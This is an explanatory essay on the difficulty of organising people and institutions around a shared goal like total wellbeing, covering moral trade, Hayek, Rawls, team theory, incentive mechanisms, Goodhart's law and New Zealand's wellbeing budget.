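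People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a dollar spent on the nation at a hundredth of a dollar spent on himself, and a dollar spent on humanity at a ten-thousandth. If he cooperates with a billion fellow nationalists, each dollar he gives is worth as much to him as ten million dollars spent on himself. If he cooperates with all ten billion people on Earth, it is worth only one million, so he will choose the nation. Cooperation may therefore fail to lead people towards the wellbeing of everyone, because the most widely shared goal isn't always the one people gain most by funding.

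The goal people share might also be bad. For example, a large majority might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, and it would then be better if they had never learned to cooperate.

### Trading with people who disagree

People can sometimes cooperate without sharing a goal. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how farm animals suffer, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, and Victoria cares about poverty but wouldn't otherwise give 1 percent of her income to fight it. They agree that she will give the 1 percent if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they value much more.

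Moral trade can also help people who are working against each other. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights campaign, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control campaign. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. The trade can work even if each believes their own side spends money twice as well as the other. Each then thinks the two political gifts together do as much good as a single $500 gift to their own campaign. Giving $2,000 to Oxfam is better if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to the campaign.

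Forethought argues that two people can gain only a limited amount by trading. If each controls half the resources and cares about something different, even a perfect trade only doubles the value each had, by giving each the full value of both halves. This limit doesn't apply to Rebecca and Christopher, because their gifts would have achieved almost nothing without the trade.

The main practical difficulty is what Ord calls factual trust, since Paul could eat a burger whenever Victoria isn't looking. Familiar remedies include checking each other's receipts, or having each person deposit money that they would lose by cheating.

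Counterfactual trust is harder to establish. Victoria has to believe that Paul would have kept eating meat without the deal, and Paul has to believe that she would not have given the money anyway. No contract can settle this, and Paul himself may not know whether he would have given up meat next year anyway. The problem gets worse the longer a deal lasts. Ord thinks it is smallest in short deals between friends, or between people whose honesty is well known.

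Someone who judges every act by its results can be hard to trade with. Under most moral theories of this kind, they should break a deal once they have received what they were promised, if nobody would find out. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong in itself is easier to trade with. People who want the greatest total wellbeing may therefore need to face penalties or have a reputation to lose before others will deal with them.

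Moral trade could also reward bad behaviour, since someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord replies that people would stop making offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good. A trade can also harm people who had no part in it. For example, two politicians may exchange votes on bills that a third group thinks are wicked.

Some moral trades have taken place. In the 2000 American presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in states where the result was not in doubt. The Nader supporter voted for Gore, where it might help to defeat George W. Bush, and the Gore supporter voted for Nader, who needed 5 percent of the national vote to qualify for federal funding. A federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal if no money changed hands. In 2012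 a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, probably because the law on political donations was unclear.

Pelc (2025) found that people are open to moral trade, even on morally fraught issues, but concluded that the design of the exchange matters. Real examples are rare, which suggests that finding partners and checking on them is a bigger obstacle than squeamishness.

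### Hayek and the missing ranking

Some critics think a society shouldn't look for one comprehensive goal. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no such goal exists for people to share. He was attacking central planning, in which the state directs the whole economy towards a purpose such as the general welfare.

A planner has to decide whether steel should go to hospitals or railways, and whether one town should get a theatre before another gets better drains. Hayek argued that the planner would need a complete ranking of everyone's needs to make every such choice. No such ranking exists, because people in a free society have never had to agree on these questions, and nobody could draw one up, since no mind can take in more than a tiny part of what millions of people need. He added that welfare "cannot be measured on a single scale of less and more".

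This argument is separate from his better-known one about knowledge scattered among many people. It also doesn't assume people are selfish. Someone who cares about everyone they know still knows only a few people, so their ranking will differ from a neighbour's.

Hayek argued that phrases such as "general welfare" hide this disagreement until somebody has to act. He compared voters who agree on having a plan, but not on its purpose, to people who commit to travelling together without choosing a destination. Even if every member of a parliament prefers some plan to none, no particular plan may have a majority. People then grow tired of parliament and hand the decisions to experts, who have to impose their own ranking of goals. Hayek thought this process led to dictatorship.

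The WELLBY is an attempt at the scale that Hayek said couldn't exist. It lets a government compare a clinic with a road without ranking every human need, because each person judges how well their own life is going. This answers part of his objection. But people who agree that wellbeing is the goal can still disagree about whether to add it up directly or give extra weight to the unhappy, and in the example of the two programmes, that choice determines which one ranks higher.

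Hayek's forecast has held up less well than his point about ranking. He warned that once a state directly controls more than half the national income, it indirectly controls almost everything. Public spending in France has exceeded half of GDP for most of the past thirty years, and France is still a democracy. However, much of that money goes to pensioners and others who spend it as they like, which is very different from the planning Hayek had in mind.

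Hayek wanted to limit common action to matters on which people agree, and he thought they would agree most easily on things that each can use for their own purposes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* makes the related point that people with very different worldviews value health, wealth and autonomy partly because all three help with almost any goal. People who agree on health today may therefore still disagree about what to do with long and healthy lives.

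### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

John Rawls gave a different reason not to base a society on one moral theory. He thought honest and intelligent people would keep disagreeing about religion and morality because the questions are hard and people bring different life experiences to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that people who understand this won't want to force their answers on others, even if they are sure they are right and have the votes to do it.

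Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, called this diversity a permanent feature of democracies. He argued that only the "oppressive use of state power" could keep everyone in a society agreed on a single comprehensive doctrine, meaning a view of what is valuable in life as a whole. He named utilitarianism as such a doctrine, so his objection applies to total wellbeing as the basis of a constitution even if utilitarians are right about morality.

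Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same basic principles of justice for different moral reasons. For example, a Christian may support religious freedom because she believes faith is worthless unless people choose it, while a utilitarian may support it because persecution causes misery.

Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement people accept only because it suits their interests for now. Two religious groups may tolerate each other because neither is strong enough to win, but the truce is in danger as soon as one of them grows. If both believe that persecution is wrong, toleration can survive a change in their numbers. In game theory terms, a *modus vivendi* lasts while the payoffs stay the same, and an overlapping consensus lasts longer because people's moral beliefs are part of their payoffs.

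Rawls accepted that such a consensus isn't always possible. *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* objects that reasonable people disagree about most political questions too, and agree on only a few very abstract ones. This is a serious problem if we want to use the consensus to decide what a government should do. People who agree that citizens are free and equal may still disagree about taxes, abortion and the length of prison sentences. It is less serious if the purpose is to let people who disagree about taxes live under the same constitution, which was closer to Rawls's aim. His view also allows a health ministry to compare treatments by wellbeing, as long as citizens' basic rights don't depend on the result.

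### Agreeing on what to do but not why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought people could often agree more easily on particular decisions than on principles. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he called the results incompletely theorised agreements. Some people want to protect an endangered species because they think we have duties to nature. Others worry about the ecosystem, or hope the species will one day provide a medicine. They can all vote for the same law. Drivers can likewise accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without a theory of punishment.

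Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court justice, on why the commission that wrote America's federal sentencing guidelines relied on past practice instead of working out what each crime deserved. Breyer said the commission couldn't work this out because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. He suggested ranking all crimes by how much punishment they merit and asking your friends to do the same, and promised that the lists wouldn't match. The commission wrote the guidelines without the kind of ranking Hayek had said was missing.

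Even John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, called happiness "much too complex and indefinite an end" to pursue directly. He thought people should pursue it through secondary ends, which people often agree on even when their ultimate standards differ.

The agreement has to be specific enough to act on. Sunstein points out that legislators often agree only that a regulation must be "feasible" or "reasonable", and leave an agency to decide what that means. Like Hayek's planners, they have agreed on a word but not on its meaning, so the argument starts again at the agency.

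Agreements that people support for different reasons can also break down when circumstances change. If chemists learn to make the medicine in a laboratory, people who wanted to save the species for its medical use may stop supporting the law, while those who believe in duties to nature will still support it.

Decisions that people accept one at a time may also produce a poor result together. Everyone might have agreed to both coal plant decisions, even though together they eliminated 100 more jobs than necessary. To avoid this, people would have to agree on one rate for trading jobs against lives, but they could do that without agreeing on why either matters.

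## Why is it hard to build institutions around one goal?

Even if people agree on how many jobs they would give up to save a life, somebody still has to find out how many jobs and deaths depend on each coal plant, get the people in charge to act on the answer, and check whether the decision worked. An institution with a single mandate, such as a ministry told to raise total wellbeing, can fail at any of these tasks. If its members sincerely held the goal, most of the motivation problems would go away. But they would still lack knowledge that other people have, and they could still mistake a good score on their chosen measure for a good result.

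### What the centre doesn't know

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek argued that people have no complete ranking of goals to share. Even if they did, his argument about knowledge would still hold. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he granted that finding the best use of a society's resources would be a matter of logic if one mind had all the relevant information. But no mind ever does, because the information exists only in scattered and often contradictory pieces.

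Much of the knowledge that decisions depend on is about particular times and places. A shipper earns his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman may know that a machine is standing idle this week. A central office can't easily gather such facts in the form of statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions.

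That man also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought prices could supply that information. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to something else. Hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce, and they don't need to share a goal.

A ministry of wellbeing can use prices too, but prices reflect what people can pay, not how much they need something. Prices also leave out anything nobody buys or sells, such as clean water in Alexander's lake.

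### Lange's reply

In the 1930s, the economist Oskar Lange tried to show that a socialist economy could use prices without private owners. Critics had said that no planner could solve the thousands of equations that describe an economy. Lange answered that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. A central board would announce prices, and the managers of state-owned firms would take those prices as given and produce as cheaply as they could. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over.

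Hayek published a sharp rejoinder to Lange in 1940. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, recounts that Lange promised to answer it that autumn but took about 25 years. By 1945 Lange had moved so far from his original position that he gave up plans for a second edition of his book. In 1967 he finally answered that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second.

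Computers have become much faster since then, which helps with solving the equations but not with finding out what to put in them. The economist Bengt Holmström learned this in his first job, at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes how the company hired him to run a planning model with thousands of variables to advise its top managers on where to invest. The people at the factories wanted to know which numbers to report to get the most money.

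After some months he advised the company to give up the model. He suspected factories would game it, but he also thought good data would have been very hard to get even if everyone had "the best of intentions". The quality of the data varied, and connected factories disagreed about the same facts. He had more success with small models for single factories. He showed the managers what the model recommended and why, and they told him what he had left out.

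### One goal and different information

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began developing the economic theory of teams in the 1950s. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Economists use the theory to study what each member should know and which rule each should follow.

For example, suppose two drivers deliver bread for a bakery and care only about its total profit. Each driver's shop is equally likely to be busy or quiet on a given day, and only that driver knows which. An extra crate earns 10 at a busy shop and 4 at a quiet one. The bakery has one spare crate, and baking a second would cost 8 in overtime.

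| | Profit if both drivers know everything | Profit if each orders a crate only when busy |
|---|---|---|
| Both shops busy | 12 | 12 |
| One shop busy | 10 | 10 |
| Both shops quiet | 4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **9** | **8** |

When both shops are quiet, neither driver orders and the spare crate goes to waste. If each driver knows only about their own shop, no other pair of rules averages more than 8. A phone call every morning would raise the average to 9, so it is worth making only if it costs less than 1. The drivers already agree completely on the goal, so more agreement can't raise the average.

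Real organisations are much harder to analyse. An early attempt to apply the theory, *Some Team Models of a Sales Organization*, used a wholesale bakery because it was extremely simple, and still had to simplify it further. People don't find the best arrangement by instinct either. In the experiment described in *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, sixty business and government executives had to design an information system for an imaginary sugar plantation, and only ten percent recommended the best one.

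In theory, planners can also sometimes allocate resources well with little communication. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) models a manager who divides a scarce material among many enterprises. The manager announces a price once, and each enterprise replies with the amount it would want at that price. This single exchange led to results as good as if the enterprises had sent the manager everything they knew about their production. As the number of enterprises grew, the percentage loss compared with everyone knowing everything shrank towards zero.

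This supports Hayek's point that a few numbers can replace a lot of detail, and Lange's point that the numbers can come from an official. But the result depends on production having a particular mathematical form, conditions at each enterprise being independent of conditions elsewhere, and managers following their instructions. The best decisions in the model would not have earned each enterprise the most profit at a common price, so a manager who cared only about his own enterprise would have had reason to depart from them.

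### When nobody can compute the best plan

Teams that act over many steps face another difficulty, because each member has to plan for everything they might see while allowing for what the others might be seeing and doing. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) establishes how hard it is for a computer to find the best joint plan in such cases.

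If a single decision-maker can see the whole situation, the time a computer needs to solve the problem grows fairly slowly with the problem's size. For a team of two or more who see different things, there is a proof that no method can always keep the time from growing very quickly. In the worst case it probably grows doubly exponentially. If a problem of size *n* took 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, size 5 would take about 4 billion steps and size 6 about 18 billion billion.

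The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor roughly a million squares wide and a million long, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Two teammates each learn the position of one random square and have to name a tile for it without talking. They fail if their answers break a rule, for example if their squares are neighbours and the tiles clash. To be sure of never failing, they must agree in advance on a pattern for all trillion squares, even though each will name only one tile.

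The two teammates want the same thing, so their motives don't cause the difficulty. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) attributes it to the lack of a shared picture of the situation, and notes that the extra difficulty disappears if everyone sees every observation. But communication alone helps less. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that it didn't reduce the worst-case difficulty in any of the classes of problem they studied.

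But these are worst cases, and a decent hospital doesn't need the best possible plan. Goldman and Zilberstein also identified useful types of team problem that a computer can solve quickly. In particular, they studied problems in which one member's actions don't change another's circumstances. An institution can sometimes get closer to this by dividing its work into parts that rarely affect one another, though the resulting plan may not be the best one.

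### Sharing out the work

So far the members have all done what the goal required. Holmström asked in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) what happens when work is a burden to the person doing it and nobody can see how hard the others are working.

Suppose two partners split their output equally. Each chooses an effort *e*, which adds *e* units of output and costs that partner *e*²/2. At that level, a little more effort costs *e* per unit, but the partner who makes it receives only half a unit of output in return. Each therefore stops at an effort of 1/2. Together they produce 1 unit at a total cost of 0.25, for a surplus of 0.75. If both chose an effort of 1, they would produce 2 units at a total cost of 1, for a surplus of 1.

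This is a social dilemma, so it helps if the partners care about each other. If each partner values a dollar for the other as much as *w* dollars for themselves, each chooses an effort of (1 + *w*)/2.

| Value of the other's dollar | Effort of each partner | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Partial commitment works quite well here, because valuing the other person's dollar at 50 cents recovers three quarters of the loss. It works much less well in a large group where people care only slightly about each other. If 100 people split the output equally and each values the others' dollars at five cents, as Ricón's 95 percent selfish people might, each chooses an effort of about 0.06, when 1 would be best.

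Holmström proved that no rule for dividing a team's output can get everyone to make the best effort if it depends only on the total and always pays out all of it. Border (2004) goes through the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. Suppose two partners are both working at the best level, and one slacks off enough to reduce output by 0.01. He saves himself about 0.01 in effort, so his pay has to fall by at least that much to deter him. Nobody can tell which partner slacked off, so both must lose 0.01. Their combined pay has to fall by 0.02 when output has fallen by only 0.01, so the difference would have to go to somebody outside the team.

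The solution is to let the team forfeit money, for example through a contract that pays each partner 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing if it falls short. If your partner works at the best level, doing the same leaves you with 0.5 after the cost of your effort, while slacking off leaves you with nothing. However, the contract replaces the social dilemma with an assurance problem. If you expect your partner to do nothing, you do nothing too, because reaching the target alone would cost you 2 and earn you 1.

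Whoever receives the forfeited output also benefits if the team fails. He could secretly pay one partner 1.2 to fall just short of the target, and keep about 0.79 for himself. A team whose members all wanted the greatest total surplus would need no contract, because each would choose an effort of 1 anyway.

### Who will tell the truth?

Institutions also depend on what people tell them. Ann, Ben and Cal's town built a clinic because it had the highest total wellbeing, 19, against 16 for a park and 15 for a road. The town had to get those numbers from the residents. Ann values the park at 7 and the clinic at 6. If she had claimed that the park was worth 10 to her and the clinic nothing, the totals would have been 19 for the park and 13 for the clinic, and the town would have built the park.

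Switching to another voting method won't solve the problem of people misreporting what they want. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem closely related to Arrow's. Suppose a voting rule can choose any of at least three options, people may have any preferences, and the rule doesn't use chance. Then either one person always gets their way, or somebody will sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences.

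The theorem doesn't cover every choice. Suppose a town is choosing only how many hours to open its library, and everyone prefers a number closer to their own ideal. The town can ask residents for their ideals and pick the median, and nobody gains by lying. If your ideal is above the median, claiming a higher number changes nothing, and claiming one below the median can only move the result further from your ideal.

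If Ann wanted the highest total wellbeing, and trusted the others to report honestly, she would have no reason to exaggerate. But people with the same goal can disagree about the facts. A doctor who is sure that the clinic will save more lives than her colleagues believe may overstate her figures to serve their shared goal. Radner's definition of a team rules this out by assuming common beliefs as well as common interests, but sincere commitment to a mandate gives people only the common interests.

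### Paying people to be honest

Under some payment schemes, even selfish people do best by answering honestly. The best known is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Everyone reports what each option is worth to them, and the option with the highest total wins. Each person then pays for the loss they impose on everyone else by changing the result. Here are the town's honest answers again, now in thousands of dollars.

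| | Park | Clinic | Road | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Cal | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| **Total** | **16** | **19** | **15** | **2** |

Without Ben, the town would have built the park, which is worth 13 to Ann and Cal together. The clinic is worth only 11 to them, so Ben pays the difference of 2. The clinic would have won without Ann or without Cal, so neither of them pays. If Ann exaggerates how much she values the park and gets it built, she reduces what Ben and Cal get from 13 to 9 and has to pay 4. She ends up with 3 instead of the 6 she would have had if she had been honest.

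In *Incentives in Teams*, the economist Theodore Groves (1973) designed a pay scheme for a company whose head office relies on reports from its division managers. The head office can't pay managers for making the right decisions unless it already knows what those decisions are. Groves instead added to each manager's own profit an amount based on what the other divisions reported. A manager then earns more only when the company as a whole does better, so selfish managers tell the truth and act as if they shared the company's goal.

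But these payments can exceed what the company earns. If three divisions earn 10 each, paying each manager the full total of 30 would cost 90. The company can deduct a charge from each manager's pay, but the charge can't depend on what that manager reports, and in general no set of charges balances the budget in every case.

The town has the opposite problem, because it has collected $2,000 from Ben and can't safely give the money to anyone involved. If it promised to split Ben's payment between Ann and Cal, Ann could gain by falsely claiming that the park was worth $9,900 to her. The clinic would still win, but Ben's payment would rise from $2,000 to $4,900, and Ann would get half. The town therefore has to send the money elsewhere or destroy it. Peters calls this unacceptable for a system that allocates donations, because donors gave the money to do good.

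VCG also fails if people agree to lie. If Ann and Cal both claim that the park is worth 20 to them, it wins, and neither pays anything because the other's claim alone was enough for it to win. Ann and Cal are each 1 better off than with honest reports, but Ben is 3 worse off.

Members can also use private payments to force a worse result. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) discusses a game in which the best outcome gives one player 1 and the other 2. The first player can publicly promise to pay the second 20 if that outcome occurs. She would then lose more than she gained from it, so she will avoid it and the second player has to give way. The first player gets 2 and the second gets nothing. The paper proposes that players make such promises only in small steps, so that either can stop before the other gains too much power.

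### When a measure becomes a target

An institution that has good information and honest members still has to find out whether it is succeeding. It can't observe a goal like wellbeing or education directly, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

In a 1975 discussion of the money supply, the economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, pointed out that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its better-known form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. At about the same time as Goodhart, the psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim, known as Campbell's law, that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the work it was supposed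 to monitor.

Some of this happens even if everybody is honest. Suppose clinics differ in quality, and luck affects their scores about as much as quality does. A clinic that scores 10 points above the average is then likely to be only about 5 points better, because high scorers also tend to be lucky. A ministry that copies the top clinics will therefore see less improvement than it expected from their scores.

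People's choices usually make it harder to build an institution around one goal. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. It uses the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics feared that these teachers would spend less time encouraging curiosity and clear writing, and the model shows when the critics would be right.

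Suppose a teacher has 10 hours to divide between test preparation and everything else, and doesn't mind which she does. Her pupils' benefit is the hours she spends on one multiplied by the hours she spends on the other, so an even split gives them 25. On a fixed salary, she might as well choose the even split. But even a tiny bonus for test preparation would lead her to spend all 10 hours on it, and the pupils' benefit would fall to zero.

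Suppose she cares about her pupils and counts each point of their benefit as 10 cents of her own money. A bonus of 40 cents an hour raises her test preparation to 7 hours, and the pupils get 21 points. If she counts each point as a full dollar, the same bonus raises it only to 5.2 hours, and they get 24.96. The more she cares about the real goal, the less harm the bonus does, but in this example it never helps. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if an employer and a worker have the same objective, the best contract has no performance pay.

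Paying for results can still make sense. The teacher in the example works 10 hours regardless, but an employer may need a bonus to get people to work at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise considering all of a worker's tasks together. An employer can encourage a task that is hard to measure by reducing the bonus on the tasks that compete with it. The employer can also give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, and offer strong incentives only to the first.

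Holmström's lecture gives two examples of how pressure to meet a target can lead people to cheat. Managers at the American bank Wells Fargo were under daily pressure to sell more products, and some opened accounts for customers without telling them. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it had to pay $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure over test results, an investigation found cheating at 44 of 56 schools. It found that 178 teachers and principals were involved in correcting pupils' answers.

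### England's health targets

England's National Health Service provides a larger test. From 2001 the government rated each hospital and ambulance trust from zero to three stars, based largely on a small number of targets, and published the ratings. Chief executives whose trusts did badly could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

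Reported performance improved a great deal. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. Long waits for planned surgery fell sharply in England, while Wales, which didn't have star ratings, made much less progress. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but many came close only after the ratings began.

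Bevan and Hood also found a lot of gaming:

- A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times so that they came in under eight minutes.
- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of letting them in.
- Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period in which the government was measuring waits.
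- Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years as a result.

The government did little to check the figures, so Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. Later research suggests that a good part of it was. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, estimated that the four-hour target shortened affected patients' waits by about 21 minutes and reduced their deaths by 14 percent. The target also led doctors to admit more patients than they otherwise would have, which cost money, but the researchers still judged the policy good value.

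Bevan and Hood divided the people who work under targets into four types. "Saints" volunteer information about their own failures. "Honest triers" don't volunteer it, but don't manipulate the figures either. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the goal but will cheat if they have a reason and an opportunity, and "rational maniacs" don't share the goal. Shared goals are therefore not enough to stop reactive gamers from cheating. A manager may sincerely want patients to be well but also want to keep her job, and she may justify cheating by telling herself that the hospital needs her. Better auditing and targets that she couldn't predict exactly would restrain her, and Bevan and Hood recommended both.

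### Who would look after the happiness index?

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, who study happiness, argue that governments should not try to maximise it. Nobody has much reason to interfere with a happiness survey that has no consequences, but once a government is judged on the results, ministers have a reason to manipulate them, as governments have done with unemployment and budget figures. Respondents could also misreport how they feel to influence policy.

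Small changes in who is surveyed could have large effects on the result. Suppose 5 percent of the population live in prisons, hospitals and hostels and rate their lives at 3 on average, while everyone else averages 7.2. The national average is then 6.99. A survey of private households alone would give an average of 7.2, and a government would have to achieve a lot to raise the true figure by as much. An independent statistics office would help prevent manipulation, as it does with unemployment figures. Publishing many indicators, as New Zealand does, makes the overall results harder to manipulate, but somebody then has to decide how much each indicator matters.

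Frey and Stutzer instead want researchers to find out which institutions tend to make people happier and to publish the results, so that citizens can argue about them and vote. The surveys would inform people's decisions without becoming the official measure of success. This avoids some of the pressure that Campbell described, but it also gives up the consistency that made a single goal attractive.

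### Voting on the goal and betting on the policy

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, an institution that would pursue one goal without relying on officials to know how to achieve it. Citizens would vote on how to measure national welfare, and betting markets would choose the policies.

For each proposal, traders would bet on future welfare in two markets. Bets in one would count only if the government adopted the proposal, and bets in the other only if it didn't. Traders would get their money back for bets that didn't count. If the prices implied a welfare score of 7.3 with the proposal and 7.2 without it, the government would adopt it.

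This deals with Hayek's problem quite well, because anyone who knows something useful can profit by trading on it, without having to send it to a ministry. It also gives people a reason to be honest, since others can profit by trading against anyone who pushes a price away from the truth. In a laboratory market run by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006), traders who had a reason to distort the price didn't make it less accurate.

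Most trials of futarchy so far come from cryptocurrency projects. MetaDAO, an organisation that runs on the Solana network, uses markets to predict the price of its token if a proposal passes and if it fails. In 2025 Optimism, another cryptocurrency project, used markets to choose five projects to receive 100,000 of its tokens each. Traders used play money to forecast which projects would attract the most deposits over the following three months, and their forecasts were far too optimistic. That is weak evidence against futarchy, because people are careless with play money and deposits depend heavily on cryptocurrency prices. Neither trial shows much about governing a country, where the goal is harder to measure than a token price and takes longer to change.

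The blogger Dynomight raised a more basic problem in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025). The prices show how well things are likely to go if the government adopts a policy, not what the policy will cause. Suppose welfare is 7.5 in a boom and 6.5 in a slump, and a tax cut lowers it by 0.1 either way. If traders think a boom is nine times as likely as a slump when the government cuts the tax, and the reverse when it doesn't, they will predict welfare of 7.3 with the cut and 6.6 without it, so the markets will favour the cut even though it does harm.

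Hanson replied that the flaw is minor and arises mainly when decision-makers know something that traders don't. He would therefore let insiders trade and have the decision follow the prices directly. Another remedy is to decide a small share of cases by lottery and let bets count only in those. The lottery's choice wouldn't depend on booms or slumps, so the prices would reflect the policy's own effect. But the government would have to obey the lottery even when it picked a policy that almost everybody thought was terrible.

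None of these repairs improves the measure of welfare that citizens voted for. If that measure had included waits for new eye patients but not for follow-up appointments, well-informed traders would have correctly predicted that delaying follow-ups would raise the score, and the markets would have approved the delays.

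## What happened when governments adopted common goals?

In 2015, the members of the United Nations agreed on a list of global goals. Several governments have also made wellbeing an official goal, though no country has let betting markets make its decisions. New Zealand went further than most by organising its budget around wellbeing in 2019 and writing the goal into law in 2020, but a later government repealed the law in 2026.

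### New Zealand's Wellbeing Budget

New Zealand's wellbeing budget began in the Treasury, the country's finance ministry. In 2011, under a government led by the centre-right National Party, the Treasury published the Living Standards Framework, a way of judging policy by more than economic growth. The Labour Party took office under Jacinda Ardern in 2017 and based its 2019 budget on the framework. For *Factors facilitating the adoption of wellbeing budgets in New Zealand*, Ortynsky, Farag and Mou (2025) interviewed 22 people with inside knowledge of the process. Most thought National had supported the approach too, but one former Treasury official said National "had no intention of taking it seriously" because people associated it with Labour.

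New Zealand Treasury's *Treasury releases Living Standards Framework Dashboard* lists 12 areas of current wellbeing, such as health, housing and social connections. It also lists four kinds of capital that future wellbeing depends on, including the natural environment and people's skills.

The 2019 budget set five priorities: moving to a low-emissions economy, helping people gain from digital technology, raising Māori and Pacific incomes and skills, reducing child poverty and family violence, and improving mental health. Gaukroger (2025) explains in *Budgeting for Wellbeing* how the government tried to steer money towards them. It committed new spending equal to 5 percent of total expenditure. Departments had to show how their requests would contribute to wellbeing or to one of the priorities, and to identify 1 percent of their existing spending that could do more for wellbeing elsewhere.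 They identified about $2 billion, and the Cabinet approved moving about $700 million.

The budget also encouraged departments to work together, which addressed a coordination failure. Suppose a programme against family violence costs the police $10 million and saves them $4 million, while saving hospitals and courts $5 million each. The government gains $4 million overall, but the police would lose $6 million by paying for it themselves, so a police chief who considers only her own budget will turn it down. In 2019, ten agencies developed a joint bid on family and sexual violence. They had good reason to cooperate, because the money came from outside their own budgets and the guidance called for evidence of collaboration. The goal worked here by changing what departments gained from cooperating, whether or not their staff had come to care more about one another's results.

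### How much spending changed

The new process did not cover most spending. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, an American health policy foundation, in 2019 the government allocated core spending on schools, hospitals and roads in the usual way.

*Wellbeing budgets and the environment* (2021) examines the advice behind environmental proposals in the first three wellbeing budgets. It was written for Simon Upton, the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, who is an independent watchdog. His staff found little evidence that much had changed. When the Treasury recommended against a proposal, it nearly always used the arguments it had long used to hold down spending. Upton saw no sign that the Treasury had rejected any proposal because the proposal might harm wellbeing. The government had also planned to review whole areas of existing spending for their effect on wellbeing, but it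 had not completed a single review by the end of 2021.

Upton also doubted that the framework had determined the priorities. The Treasury's main analysis of current wellbeing left out four of the 12 areas. The environment was one of them, because the survey the Treasury relied on didn't cover it. Yet a low-emissions economy was one of the five priorities, so ministers must have had other grounds for choosing it. They consulted science advisers, but Upton concluded that politics and the available data largely drove the choice of priorities.

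Upton's example of a successful proposal was a $100 million programme to remove wild conifers, which had been spreading for decades. By the time the government funded it, farmers were losing land, tourist businesses were losing their views and some towns faced a greater risk of fire. Upton thought these problems had persuaded the government, and that making wellbeing the official goal had probably not been decisive.

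In 2024, the public management researcher Derek Gill looked beyond the environment and concluded that wellbeing budgeting had made no appreciable difference to major budget decisions, apart from a few small programmes. Mental health may be an exception. Arthur Grimes, an economist and former chair of New Zealand's central bank, criticised the Treasury's framework but thought the 2019 budget had probably put more emphasis on mental health than it otherwise would have.

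The goal had little visible effect on the decisions that Upton's staff could trace. This isn't a proper test, because nobody knows what a Labour government would have spent without the framework, and the framework had been in place for only one ordinary budget before the pandemic.

### The limit on borrowing

The government also aimed to reduce its net debt to 20 percent of GDP by 2022. It set its fiscal targets separately from the wellbeing process, so the wellbeing priorities could influence how it divided the money but not how much there was. Critics called the result "wellbeing on a budget", and Gaukroger argues that the separate targets limited what the budget could achieve.

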